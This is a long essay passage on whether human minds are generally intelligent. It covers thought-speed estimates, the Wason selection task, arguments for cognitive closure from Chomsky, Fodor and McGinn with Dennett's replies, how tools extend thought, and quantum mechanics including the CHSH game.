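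The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister's list also includes 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 13 for listening to English. Speech and listening differ partly because the 39 comes from a study that counted syllables, while the 13 comes from counting letters. Zheng and Meister aren't troubled by a factor of three or four, because they are trying to explain a factor of a hundred million.

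A more serious objection is that the measure leaves out some of what people do. A typist who presses a key slightly harder produces the same text, so the extra force is not counted. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that someone turning a Rubik's cube is also positioning fingers, steadying a grip and correcting by touch, and none of this adds to the total. In a published comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Zheng and Meister reply to a related objection about unconscious learning by calculating that kittens raised among vertical stripes picked up only about two bits from the experience, because the range of angles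 they saw shrank from 180 degrees to 40. But a single statistic about stripes is weak evidence for a limit on everything an animal learns without noticing, let alone on what a child absorbs while learning to speak.

The estimate is therefore most defensible as a claim about deliberate thinking, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether humans are generally intelligent. Even then, it measures how fast a mind works, not which subjects it can work on. If anything, it is slight evidence against the view that the mind is a bundle of specialists. People play Tetris, type and memorise cards at similar speeds, although these tasks have little in common, as we would expect if all three depended on one shared process.

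People also seem to think deliberately about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, though a player who could follow them all at once would have an enormous advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for this limit is "a deep mystery".

### Good enough decisions

In the 1950s, before most of these measurements existed, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon worked out how such limits affect decisions. Economists had assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Simon pointed out that nobody has the time, information or computing power to do so, and called decision-making within those limits bounded rationality. Someone selling a house, for example, can't wait to see every possible offer, so they settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it,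 a strategy Simon called satisficing.

Bounded rationality, which is sometimes cited as proof that human minds are narrow, applies to any agent with more options than it can examine. Chess programs also search only a tiny part of the game and stop when their time runs out. Simon thought a mind with tight limits could still have wide scope. In the late 1950s he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which compared its current situation with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It solved only small, well-defined puzzles, so it was less general than its name. They based it on the idea that a slow thinker with a few rules of thumb could still make progress on many kinds of problem.

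### The Wason selection task

People sometimes fail for reasons other than slowness or a small memory. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle that requires almost no speed or memory. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

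The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is behind it. Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled several experiments in 1970 and found that only 4 per cent of 128 participants had chosen the right pair. Later studies have usually found about 10 per cent.

Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students a version with the same logic, in which they imagined being a police officer enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card showed a drinker's age on one side and their drink on the other. Nearly three quarters of the students chose the right cards, while none solved the version with letters and numbers.

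| What the visible side shows | Letters and numbers | Drinking age | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "if" part is true | E | drinking beer | yes |
| The "if" part is false | K | drinking cola | no |
| The "then" part is true | 4 | aged 22 | no |
| The "then" part is false | 7 | aged 16 | yes |

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby attribute the difference to a module, a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem. Our ancestors lived by exchanging favours, and anyone who couldn't spot people taking a benefit without giving anything in return would have lost out. On this view, people solve the beer problem with a mechanism for detecting cheats, which a problem about vowels doesn't activate.

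Familiarity with drinking laws might also explain the result, so Cosmides (1989) used unfamiliar rules. One was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. When the story made cassava a prized food that only tattooed men had earned, about three quarters of the participants solved the task. When the rule merely described who ate what, a quarter or fewer did. She then swapped the two halves, so that the rule became "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava". The correct answer was now to check the tattooed men and the men who weren't eating cassava, but most participants still looked for cheats by checking the cassava eaters and the men without tattoos.

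Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) later tested a man with brain damage on two kinds of rule. He solved about 70 per cent of the problems about safety precautions and about 39 per cent of those about social exchange, while comparison subjects did about equally well on both. This fits the idea that people have a separate mechanism for reasoning about social exchange, but the evidence comes from only one patient.

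Critics have offered less specialised explanations. Cheng and Holyoak (1985) proposed that people learn a general scheme for permissions from everyday life. They tested a rule with almost no content, that to take action A one must first satisfy precondition P. This rule mentions no benefit and no cheat, yet about 61 per cent of people solved it, against 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides replied that people do worse on permission rules when nobody gains anything by breaking them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the beer and card versions are different problems, because in the first people look for who is breaking a rule already in force, while in the second they have to work out whether the rule is true. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) got high success rates on some purely factual rules by making the exceptions easy to imagine and worth looking for.

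Cosmides's swapped rule remains good evidence that people attend to cheats, but learning or the wording of the story could explain this without a dedicated module. All sides accept that content has a large effect on performance, which matters more for the question of generality. If people used an all-purpose logic, they would find the task as easy with vowels as with beer.

Failures like these can persist after training. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986) found that a semester's course in logic hardly improved students' performance on the selection task. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, argues instead that the brain is mostly a general learner with few built-in skills, so that many biases show what people haven't had the time or motivation to learn. Its best evidence is an experiment in which researchers redirected the nerves from a ferret's eyes to the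 part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to see, though less well than normal visual cortex. This is strong evidence that brain tissue is flexible, but it doesn't guarantee that an adult will learn abstract logic.

Discussion helps more. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of students working alone solved the task, compared with about 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Evidently, most people can recognise the right answer when someone explains it, even if they wouldn't have found it themselves.

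### Is Magnus Carlsen bad at chess?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues judge humans by a harsher standard, comparing them with machines rather than with each other. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a modern computer beats him easily, and a program that strong isn't especially hard to write. They conclude that he "is not objectively good at chess" and only seems good because other people are worse. Since he has adapted to chess about as well as any human can, they take his weakness as a sign that humans adapt badly to tasks evolution did not prepare them for.

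This is a better argument than a list of things people can't do, because it concerns what someone achieves after a lifetime of practice. But losing to a chess program shows a limit on depth in one domain, and generality concerns breadth. A decathlete who loses to specialist sprinters is still an all-rounder. The word "objectively" also overstates the case, because Goldfeder and colleagues compare people with machines instead of with other people. Perfect play is the only standard that depends on neither, and nobody knows how far today's programs are from it.

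People who argue that humans are specialists also cite Moravec's paradox. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to us but is hard for machines, while chess feels hard to us but turned out to be much easier for machines. Our ability to walk evolved over a very long time, whereas we never evolved to play chess, so how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how difficult it is. But the paradox also counts against the claim that people are specialists, because they can play chess, do long division and write legal contracts with a brain that has no special equipment for any of them. Slow, effortful performance at an unfamiliar task is what you would expect from a general ability working without a specialised one.

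Goldfeder and colleagues use echolocation, which bats do superbly, as their animal example of a skill humans cannot perform at a high level. They are right about the level, but echolocation is an unfortunate example of a skill outside the human range. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less precisely than bats. According to *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, brain scans show that these people rely mostly on brain regions that normally process sight.

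Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) suggests that people can reason in a general way but do so only when they concentrate, which they often don't. Constantin found that she could skim text by GPT-2, an early language model, without noticing that it made no sense. She also recalls job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, though most then failed a simple mathematical problem. She suggests that much ordinary talk needs only a feel for which words go together.

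Her evidence is mostly introspection and anecdote, though many readers will recognise the experience. If she is right, we will underestimate what people can do when we survey their everyday behaviour, and overestimate it when we judge by their fluent conversation. An ability that takes effort is still an ability, even when people aren't using it. But concentration isn't always enough, since most of Wason's participants failed to solve a laboratory puzzle even though they were trying.

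### What do pencil and paper repair?

If these limits only make people slow, they don't show that any subject is out of reach. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* makes this point with the Intel 486, a slow computer chip from 1989. It couldn't finish some calculations in our lifetimes, but that doesn't show that it is a different kind of machine from a faster one. Similarly, in 1952 Alan Turing played a game of chess by following his own program on paper. He took about half an hour over each move and lost to his colleague Alick Glennie. Anyone could follow a modern program in the same way, given several lifetimes.

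Paper helps much more with limits on memory. Halford's five-way interaction left trained academics guessing, but it can be worked out on paper in half an hour. Five yes-or-no variables divide people into 32 groups, each with its own average result. You write down the 32 averages and subtract them in pairs that differ only on the first variable, which gives 16 differences. You subtract those in pairs that differ only on the second variable to get eight, then continue to four, two and one. The last number is the five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, and you never have to think about more than two numbers at once.

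Notation also helps by packing a complicated idea into a single chunk. Once a mathematician has defined a "group", the word takes up one place in working memory instead of several. Xie and Alanwar measured this compression in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics in which definitions build on other definitions. They found that the length of a definition written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, while the length mathematicians actually write stays roughly constant.

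Laboratory studies of working memory usually don't allow aids such as notes. *Regulating Memory Use* points out that experimenters typically decide how much people must remember, whereas in most everyday activities people decide for themselves. The limit of about four chunks is real, but results from tests that forbid notes are weak evidence of what a person can work out at a desk with them.

Other limits remain even with unlimited paper. People can only read what they have written down at human speed. Xie and Alanwar give a typical reading speed for non-fiction of 238 words per minute. A person who read for eight hours every day for sixty years would get through about 2.5 billion words, or some 28,000 books of 90,000 words each. A large library holds millions of books, so nobody could read them all, and storing them together doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when an idea in one is related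 to an idea in another.

A person working on paper still has to choose the next step. Wason's four cards are in full view, so there is nothing to remember, yet people pick the wrong one. The 31 subtractions work because somebody already knows that subtraction is the right method. Paper is more useful to someone who has a procedure than to someone who doesn't know what they are looking for.

Even with a procedure, a person may finish the subtractions, trust the final number and still be unable to picture what it means. Halford described this kind of gap in an earlier University of Queensland announcement (1998). An overloaded person typically has all the knowledge and skills the task requires, but fails because there is too much to combine in a single decision. Breaking a problem into small steps avoids this when understanding the steps is enough. If some truth makes sense only to a mind that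 can hold ten or twenty related things at once, working on paper could help people check it but not understand it.

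## Are some truths closed to the human mind?

If the human mind were built so that it could never grasp some truth, writing things down, taking more time or being taught would not help. Philosophers call this limit cognitive closure, and it would be much more serious than a small working memory.

The linguist Noam Chomsky did much to start the modern debate. In 1976 he divided the open questions about language and mind into problems, which seem solvable with methods we understand fairly well, and mysteries, which are as obscure now as when people first asked about them. He admitted that the division was partly a subjective judgement about progress so far. But he suspected that some mysteries are permanent because human minds aren't equipped to solve them, and one of his candidates was what causes people to act as they do. Later writers mostly use "mystery" in this stronger sense.

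Chomsky's reason was that a mind's abilities and limits come from the same source. In his view, children learn a language quickly from patchy evidence because they consider only certain kinds of grammar, and they would struggle with a language that broke the pattern. He thought that scientists likewise succeed because only a few candidate theories occur to them for any body of evidence, and that they fail when the true theory isn't among them.

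This is close to the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, but a learner can favour some possibilities without excluding the rest, as Solomonoff induction does. Chomsky's argument works only if the mind's preferences are so rigid that no evidence could overcome them, as with the rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73.

### Does every mind have limits on what it can think?

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) called this kind of limit epistemic boundedness and argued that every mind has it.

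1. Every mind has a definite structure, which limits the concepts it can acquire. **(Disputed)**
2. A mind can't have a thought that requires a concept it can't acquire.
3. Therefore, for every mind, there are thoughts it can't have.

He added that nobody would be impressed by an argument that spiders must be able to grasp the true science. We accept this limit for every other species, so he saw no reason to make an exception for our own.

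Fodor thought that the mind contains modules, but he suspected that thinking itself isn't modular. His argument applies to a general mind as much as to a narrow one, so it counts against human generality only if "general" means having no limits at all. It also doesn't show that the thoughts we can't have are important, since a mind without the concept of a Tuesday would miss many truths but no scientific ones.

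The dispute is mostly over the first premise. Fodor believed that people never really learn new basic concepts, so every concept they use is innate. If so, the stock of concepts is fixed at birth and boundedness follows easily. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, pointed out that on this view Aristotle was born with the concepts of an aeroplane and an electron but never used them. People also seem to borrow concepts from one another. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether a tree is an elm, and ask a gardener. Borrowing a concept doesn't guarantee a deep understanding of it, but it makes the range of possible thoughts hard to infer from the structure of one brain.

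Besides a fixed stock of concepts, *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) identifies limits of syntax, abduction and implementation as possible barriers. Roughly, a mind might have the right concepts but no way to combine them, or be able to understand a hypothesis that it would never think of, or lack the memory to work with it. Teaching could supply the missing hypothesis, and writing things down could often make up for limited memory, so neither of those limits would permanently close off truths to people who have help.

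### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Fodor's conclusion doesn't identify any particular truth that is closed to us, but the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed one in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989): how the brain produces consciousness. He defined a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory.

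This definition excludes much ordinary ignorance. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that the limit must lie in the knower, hold in principle and be complete. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe because of where we are, and an alien living here would have the same trouble however its mind worked.

McGinn's argument runs as follows.

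1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness.
2. People could discover P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience doesn't reveal how it depends on the brain.
4. The senses show the brain only as something laid out in space, and no spatial property could explain consciousness. **(Disputed)**
5. Theories that explain what the senses reveal about the brain never need to mention P. **(Disputed)**
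6. Therefore P is closed to the human mind.

The first premise expresses McGinn's rejection of miracles. Life came from lifeless matter because of how that matter was organised, and he thinks the same must be true of consciousness. The third premise is also plausible, since you can attend to a pain for as long as you like without learning anything about neurons.

McGinn supports the fourth premise by asking readers to imagine a visible feature of a brain that would remove the mystery, and he predicts that they will fail. For the fifth, he suggests that people form ideas of unobservable things by analogy with observable ones, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. More physical properties are enough to explain a brain's physical behaviour, so explaining that behaviour will never give you a reason to introduce consciousness or whatever explains consciousness.

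But researchers collect people's reports of what they are experiencing along with measurements of their brains, and then try to explain why some brain activity goes with pain and other activity with the smell of coffee. A theory of those pairings would need P. McGinn argues that concepts drawn from either kind of evidence alone can't connect the two, but this doesn't show that nobody could form a new concept from both together. Physicists have also formed concepts, such as fields and curved spacetime, that go well beyond tiny copies of visible things.

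McGinn has a separate argument about bats. He thinks people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. A general theory of consciousness would have to explain what echolocation is like for a bat, and anyone who understood the theory would then know what it is like. Since we can't know that, he concludes that such a theory is beyond human understanding. Dennett objects that McGinn merely assumes we can't know what echolocation is like for a bat. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, which makes the assumption less obvious than it sounds, although their experience may be nothing like a bat's.

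McGinn attributes the limit to the way humans form concepts, through perception and introspection, rather than to a lack of intelligence. He expects descendants with much larger frontal lobes to be just as stumped if they still form concepts this way. He also thinks the explanation of consciousness may be simple. Consciousness appeared well before language in evolution, so he suspects that it took less biological engineering, even though we understand language better. If he is right, how hard a question is for humans is a poor guide to how complicated its answer is.

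He leaves open whether any possible mind could find the answer. Perhaps a mind could think about brains without using its senses, as we think about numbers. If no mind could find the answer, our failure would reflect a limit on everyone, like our inability to store a table with $2^{300}$ rows.

### How far does the comparison with animals go?

Closure seems plausible mainly because other species have limits to what they can understand. Chomsky's example is a rat in a maze where the correct turn depends on prime numbers. The rat might memorise the turns at junctions 2, 3, 5 and 7, but it would not know what to do at 11, and supporters of closure think no amount of training would change that. McGinn adds that a monkey may be able to understand things a rat cannot, and we may be able to understand things a monkey cannot. Human brains evolved in the same way as theirs, so it would be surprising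 if we could understand everything.

This is a reasonable argument for taking closure seriously, but it depends on humans differing from other animals only in degree. Some differences of degree cross a threshold, as when a small addition to a simple machine makes it Turing-complete. David Deutsch thinks humans crossed a similar threshold in their ability to explain things.

Dennett replies that the monkey is a poor model for our situation. It can't understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". We do understand questions about consciousness, as McGinn's own book shows, because language extends what a brain can do. Dennett therefore asks McGinn for a real example of a creature that can understand a question but could never understand its answer.

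McGinn's paper offers two possible examples of minds that can understand a question but not answer it. He suggests that children are often in this position, but for them it is temporary. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could notice that a gas's pressure rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. This description is coherent, but the mind is hypothetical. Halford's five-way interactions are a real case in which people understood a question and couldn't answer it in their heads, but they could have answered it on paper.

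Dennett's point is strong against McGinn but much weaker against closure in general. If closed truths are ones we can't ask about, consciousness is a bad example, because people have puzzled over it for centuries. Good examples would be questions that have never occurred to anyone. If such questions existed, we would expect them to be missing from our list of puzzles.

Dennett also finds it odd that Chomsky and Fodor celebrate our ability to understand infinitely many sentences and then deny that we could understand the ones that explain free will or consciousness. But the two claims are compatible, because an infinite collection can leave things out, as the even numbers leave out 7.

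### Can we have a true theory that we can't make sense of?

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn fails to distinguish two kinds of understanding. People have representational access to something if they can produce a true theory of it. They have psychological understanding if a theory makes intuitive sense to them. A false theory can make intuitive sense, as Ptolemy's astronomy did, with the sun going round the earth. Scientists could also test and use a true theory even if it never made sense to anyone.

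| Can people reach the true theory? | Does a theory make sense to them? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | Germs cause disease |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| No | Yes, a false one | Philosophers who think they have explained consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No | McGinn's own view of his position |

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most that the true theory of consciousness would baffle us, which leaves open whether we could find it. They also note that intuitions can change. The idea that invisible organisms kill people once seemed as absurd as anything in modern physics.

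This criticism works against McGinn's fourth premise. He rules out every visible feature of the brain because none would satisfy us, but a property could explain consciousness even if we didn't feel that it did. Neuroscientists might already have measured it. The criticism misses his fifth premise, which is about whether people could form the concept of P. McGinn thinks we would stop being puzzled if God gave us P, so his claim here is that we can't arrive at the theory ourselves.

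Vlerick and Boudry concede that they haven't shown that the human mind can understand everything. To prove that a question is closed to us, they say, someone would have to show that no possible future science will answer it. Nobody has come close to showing this for consciousness, but few claims about the limits of anything could meet that standard.

A theory that people can state, test and apply counts as a success for general intelligence even if it never feels right. Anyone who also wants theories to make sense to people, as Descartes probably did, will count one that nobody can make sense of as a partial failure.

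### Do tools remove the limit?

Dennett thinks McGinn would be right if we had only our brains to think with. Without pencil and paper, he says, people couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus. But scientists also have tools and each other. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, develop this reply by distinguishing several forms of cognitive limitation and asking how people overcome them. Instruments let us detect what we can't sense, notation lets us handle what we can't hold in mind, and collaboration lets a group work out what no member could alone. These aids can be combined, as when a computer analyses data from a telescope and a team argues about the result.

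People can keep combining such aids and inventing new ones, so Boudry and his co-authors argue in *The end of science?* that anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to an answer. They are right that one person's unaided limits can't establish the limits of science. But an endless supply of combinations may still miss something, just as the endless series of even numbers leaves out every odd number, so anyone who claims that some combination will always work has just as much to prove.

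David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem with William Macready, questions how much language and mathematics can help us understand in *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022). A paramecium, a single-celled organism, doesn't even have the idea of asking a question, and Wolpert wonders whether some things are as far beyond us as questions are beyond it. He thinks language is severely limited, though people usually praise it for extending our minds. Every sentence and every mathematical proof is a finite string of symbols from a small set. He asks whether mathematics has this form because reality does or because of how our minds work.

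This would undermine the appeal to tools, because notation, computer programs and scientific collaboration all depend on finite strings of symbols. If no finite string can express something, a longer string or a bigger team won't capture it.

It's less clear what finite strings could leave out. They can describe every computer program, so they can describe any process that a computer could simulate. An alien notation with a million symbols couldn't describe anything more, as long as its sentences were finite, because we could recode each symbol as a row of 0s and 1s. So Wolpert's worry is strongest if the world contains something that no computer could simulate, or if understanding something takes more than having a correct description of it. The second possibility is more troubling, because we could copy out the aliens' textbooks in binary and still not understand them.

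Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, considers alien scientists whose theories we could not understand. He argues that even then, our biology might shut us out of some ways of representing the world without shutting us out of any part of it. A bat and a person represent the same cave very differently, but both can tell where the wall is.

### Could anyone find a blind spot?

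LeCun's explanation is that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Each eye has a literal blind spot, a patch with no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, and people don't notice a hole in what they see. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte knew from dissecting eyes where the nerve was, and wondered what happened to light that fell there. He stared at one piece of paper on a wall and found that another, off to the side, disappeared. A gap that we can't perceive may therefore be easy to find by other means.

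Ultraviolet light is a similar case. In 1801 Johann Ritter used a prism to cast a spectrum onto paper soaked in silver chloride, which darkens in light. The paper darkened fastest just beyond the violet end, where he could see nothing. John Lubbock later found that ants carry their young out of ultraviolet light, so they evidently detect it. As McGinn says, the invisible parts of the spectrum are just as real as the visible ones.

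In these cases, people found the gaps because what they were missing affected something they could observe, and because they already had the concepts to interpret those effects. Ritter, for example, could think of light that he couldn't see. With a conceptual blind spot, we might observe the effects but be unable to form the idea that explains them. They would look either like a regularity that nobody could explain or like noise, as with the hidden structure that LeCun imagines in a gas.

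Neither would be decisive, because a question that people will answer next century looks the same today. McGinn calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also admits that John Locke seems to have been wrong to think that the true science of matter was beyond us. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the sun from the dark lines in its light.

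The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own. This is good evidence that we have blind spots now. But we know about those failures only because somebody eventually conceived of the better theory, so history can only provide examples of temporary blind spots.

LeCun's explanation doesn't fill the gap, because it predicts the same feeling whether or not the mind is narrow. This is easy to see with odds. If N means that human minds are narrow, G means that they are general and F means that we feel general, then

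$$\frac{P(N \mid F)}{P(G \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid N)}{P(G)} \cdot \frac{P(N)}{P(F \mid G)}$$

If narrow minds can't perceive what they lack, they will feel general about as reliably as general minds do. P(F | N) and P(F | G) are then nearly equal, so the feeling barely changes the odds and is little evidence for either blind spots or generality.

The claim that there is some truth humans can never grasp is also nearly impossible to refute, since however many truths people learn, there might be another they can't. Nobody could confirm it by giving an example they understood, either. Evidence would have to come from outside our species, as it does for rats. We know what a rat misses in the maze because we understand prime numbers and it doesn't. If alien scientists made predictions that always came true, and generations of people failed to follow their explanations despite patient teaching,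 we would have good reason to think we were missing something.

Evidence might also come from a theory of how human minds form concepts, if it were precise enough to show which concepts they can't form. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* raises the hope that we could measure our "cognitive space from within" and set aside the questions that fall outside it. Mathematicians have found a limit of this kind for computers. Programs are finite strings, so you could put them all in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can cover all the real numbers. Most real numbers therefore have a sequence of digits that no program can print. The proof relies on an exact definition of a program, and nobody has an equally exact account of how people form concepts.

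## Does quantum mechanics reveal a blind spot?

Quantum mechanics describes how matter and light behave at the scale of atoms. Its predictions are extremely accurate, which people can cite as evidence that human minds are general. But the physicists who use the theory disagree about what it means, and others can cite that disagreement as evidence that human minds are narrow.

### Minds made for medium-sized things

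In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) suspected that the universe is stranger than anyone imagines, and even "queerer than we can suppose", because every philosophical system he had met felt much too simple. The line comes from an essay about how the world might seem to non-human minds, though people often apply it to quantum mechanics.

He discussed quantum theory in another essay in the book, about scale. He thought people could usefully picture a model up to a hundred million times life size, at which an atom is just under an inch across. Inside the atom, he wrote, "visual imagination does not help us" and we have to rely on mathematics. But he thought we can still think about things we can't picture. Nobody can imagine a parsec, an astronomer's unit of about 19 trillion miles, "but one can think of it, and think of it clearly".

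The biologist Richard Dawkins (2005), in *Why the universe seems so strange*, gave an evolutionary explanation for this. Our ancestors dealt with medium-sized objects moving at moderate speeds, and our brains evolved to make sense of that range, which he calls Middle World. A rock is almost entirely empty space, but we perceive it as solid because our hands can't go through it. Surface tension would matter more to a small insect than gravity would. Dawkins compares Middle World to visible light, a narrow band of a much wider spectrum.

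This is a plausible account of why the very small, the very large and the very fast seem strange. It doesn't explain why quantum mechanics has been so much harder to make sense of than relativity, since our ancestors never travelled close to the speed of light either. The physicist Richard Feynman drew this contrast just before his most famous remark about quantum mechanics.

### What did Feynman say nobody understands?

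In a 1964 lecture, Feynman said he thought that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". He contrasted it with relativity, which newspapers had once claimed only twelve people understood. Feynman thought many more than twelve did. Information Philosopher's *Probability and Uncertainty* reproduces the text of the lecture.

He was introducing an experiment in which electrons pass through a plate with two holes and land on a screen. At some places on the screen, electrons arrive when either hole is open alone, but almost none arrive when both are open. To calculate how many arrive, physicists give each route a number called an amplitude, add the amplitudes and square the total. In the simplest case, the amplitudes at such a place are 1 and −1. The count is proportional to 1 when either hole is open alone, because 1² and (−1)² both equal 1, but when both are open it is proportional to (1 − 1)²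 = 0. If you set up a light to see which hole each electron uses, the cancellation disappears and the counts from the two holes add up.

Feynman told his audience that the correct equations were found in 1925 or 1926 and that "now we know how the electrons and light behave". He said the remaining difficulty was psychological and came from asking "But how can it be like that?", which he took to express a vain desire to see electrons in terms of something familiar. In this context, the remark means that no familiar model fits.

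Later in the lecture he made a stronger claim, that nobody knows of any machinery behind the pattern or can explain it more deeply than he just had. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, quotes his book *QED*, where he said his physics students didn't understand the theory because he didn't either. Dawkins attributes to him a more extreme line that isn't in the lecture, "If you think you understand quantum theory, you don't understand quantum theory". Taken literally, this means nobody could ever be right to think they understood it.

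Feynman was too quick to dismiss hidden machinery. He argued that if something at the source decided which hole each electron would use, the count with both holes open would have to equal the sum of the counts with each hole open alone. But David Bohm had already published a theory in 1952 that produces the observed pattern. In it, each electron goes through one hole while a wave goes through both and steers the electron. Physicists disagree about whether Bohm was right, but the machinery he proposed is quite easy to picture for a single electron.

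### The CHSH game

Another example, a game for two players, shows what is strange about the theory without requiring any physics. It is named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who in 1969 turned a theorem of John Bell's into a practical experiment. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. A referee tosses a coin for each of them to choose question 0 or question 1. Each player hears only their own question and answers yes or no. They win if their answers match, unless both were asked question 1, in which case their answers must differ. They know these rules and can plan together beforehand.

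Suppose they agree in advance on what each will answer to each question. To win every time, Alice's answer to 0 must match both of Bob's answers, so Bob's two answers must be the same. But Alice's answer to 1 must match Bob's answer to 0 and differ from his answer to 1, so Bob's two answers must be different. No plan can do both, so every plan loses for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of questions and wins at most 75 per cent of the time. They can reach 75 per cent by always saying yes. Tossing coins to choose between plans doesn't help, because an average of plans can't beat the best of them.

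Players who share entangled particles can do better. Entangled particles have a joint quantum state that can't be broken down into a separate state for each particle. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive one photon, a particle of light, from an entangled pair. Each sends their photon to a polarising filter and answers yes if it passes and no if it doesn't. With a suitable pair, their answers match with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. Alice sets her filter to 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1. Bob uses 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1.

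| Alice's question | Bob's question | To win, answers must | If both always say yes | Angle between filters | Chance of winning with photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match | win | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 0 | 1 | match | win | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0 | match | win | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 1 | 1 | differ | lose | 67.5° | 85.4% |

In the first three rows the chance of winning is

$$\cos^2 22.5^\circ = \frac{2+\sqrt{2}}{4} \approx 0.854$$

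In the last row the photons do the same thing only 14.6 per cent of the time, so the players again win 85.4 per cent of the time. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no other use of quantum mechanics does better.

In 2015 a team in Delft tested this using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, too far for light to carry a message between them during a round, and won about 80 per cent of 245 rounds. Other groups have since beaten the 75 per cent limit with far more data. Alice and Bob can't use the effect to send messages, because each of them says yes half the time whatever the other does.

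The rules of the game involve nothing small or fast. You can be puzzled by it without picturing an electron, because winning more than 75 per cent of the time means that two assumptions can't both be true, though each seems like common sense. One is that each photon already has a fixed result for each question the referee could ask. The other is that what happens in one room doesn't depend on what the referee asks in the other. Middle World does explain why we make these assumptions, because medium-sized objects reliably fit both, but the problem isn't simply that photons are too small to imagine.

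A computer can also simulate the game by working out both players' answers together, although two computers that can't communicate are still limited to 75 per cent. So finite strings of symbols can describe the result, even though it is hard to understand. Wolpert feared that some parts of reality might be impossible to describe this way.

### Predicting, calculating, explaining and visualising

"Understanding" a theory can mean being able to do at least four things: calculate numbers from its equations, predict what an instrument will show, explain why a result happens, or visualise how it happens. Predicting doesn't always require calculating from a theory. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses from cycles in their records, although they had no theory of gravity.

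The best evidence that physicists can calculate and predict comes from the magnetism of the electron, which acts as a tiny magnet. Measured in a natural unit, the strength of this magnet is g/2, and Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 makes it exactly 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, adds a series of corrections:

$$\frac{g}{2} = 1 + \frac{x}{2} + c_2x^2 + c_3x^3 + c_4x^4 + c_5x^5 + \dots, \qquad x = \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

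Here α is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137. Physicists must calculate the numbers $c_2$ to $c_5$, and other known forces and particles add some smaller terms. You can work out the first correction on a calculator. It is 0.0011614, which brings the total to 1.0011614.

The later corrections are much harder to calculate. Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, report that the fourth includes 891 Feynman diagrams, each standing for a calculation, and the fifth includes 12,672. Some integrals have as many as 20 dimensions. Nobody does these calculations in their head, and the fifth correction required numerical work on computers.

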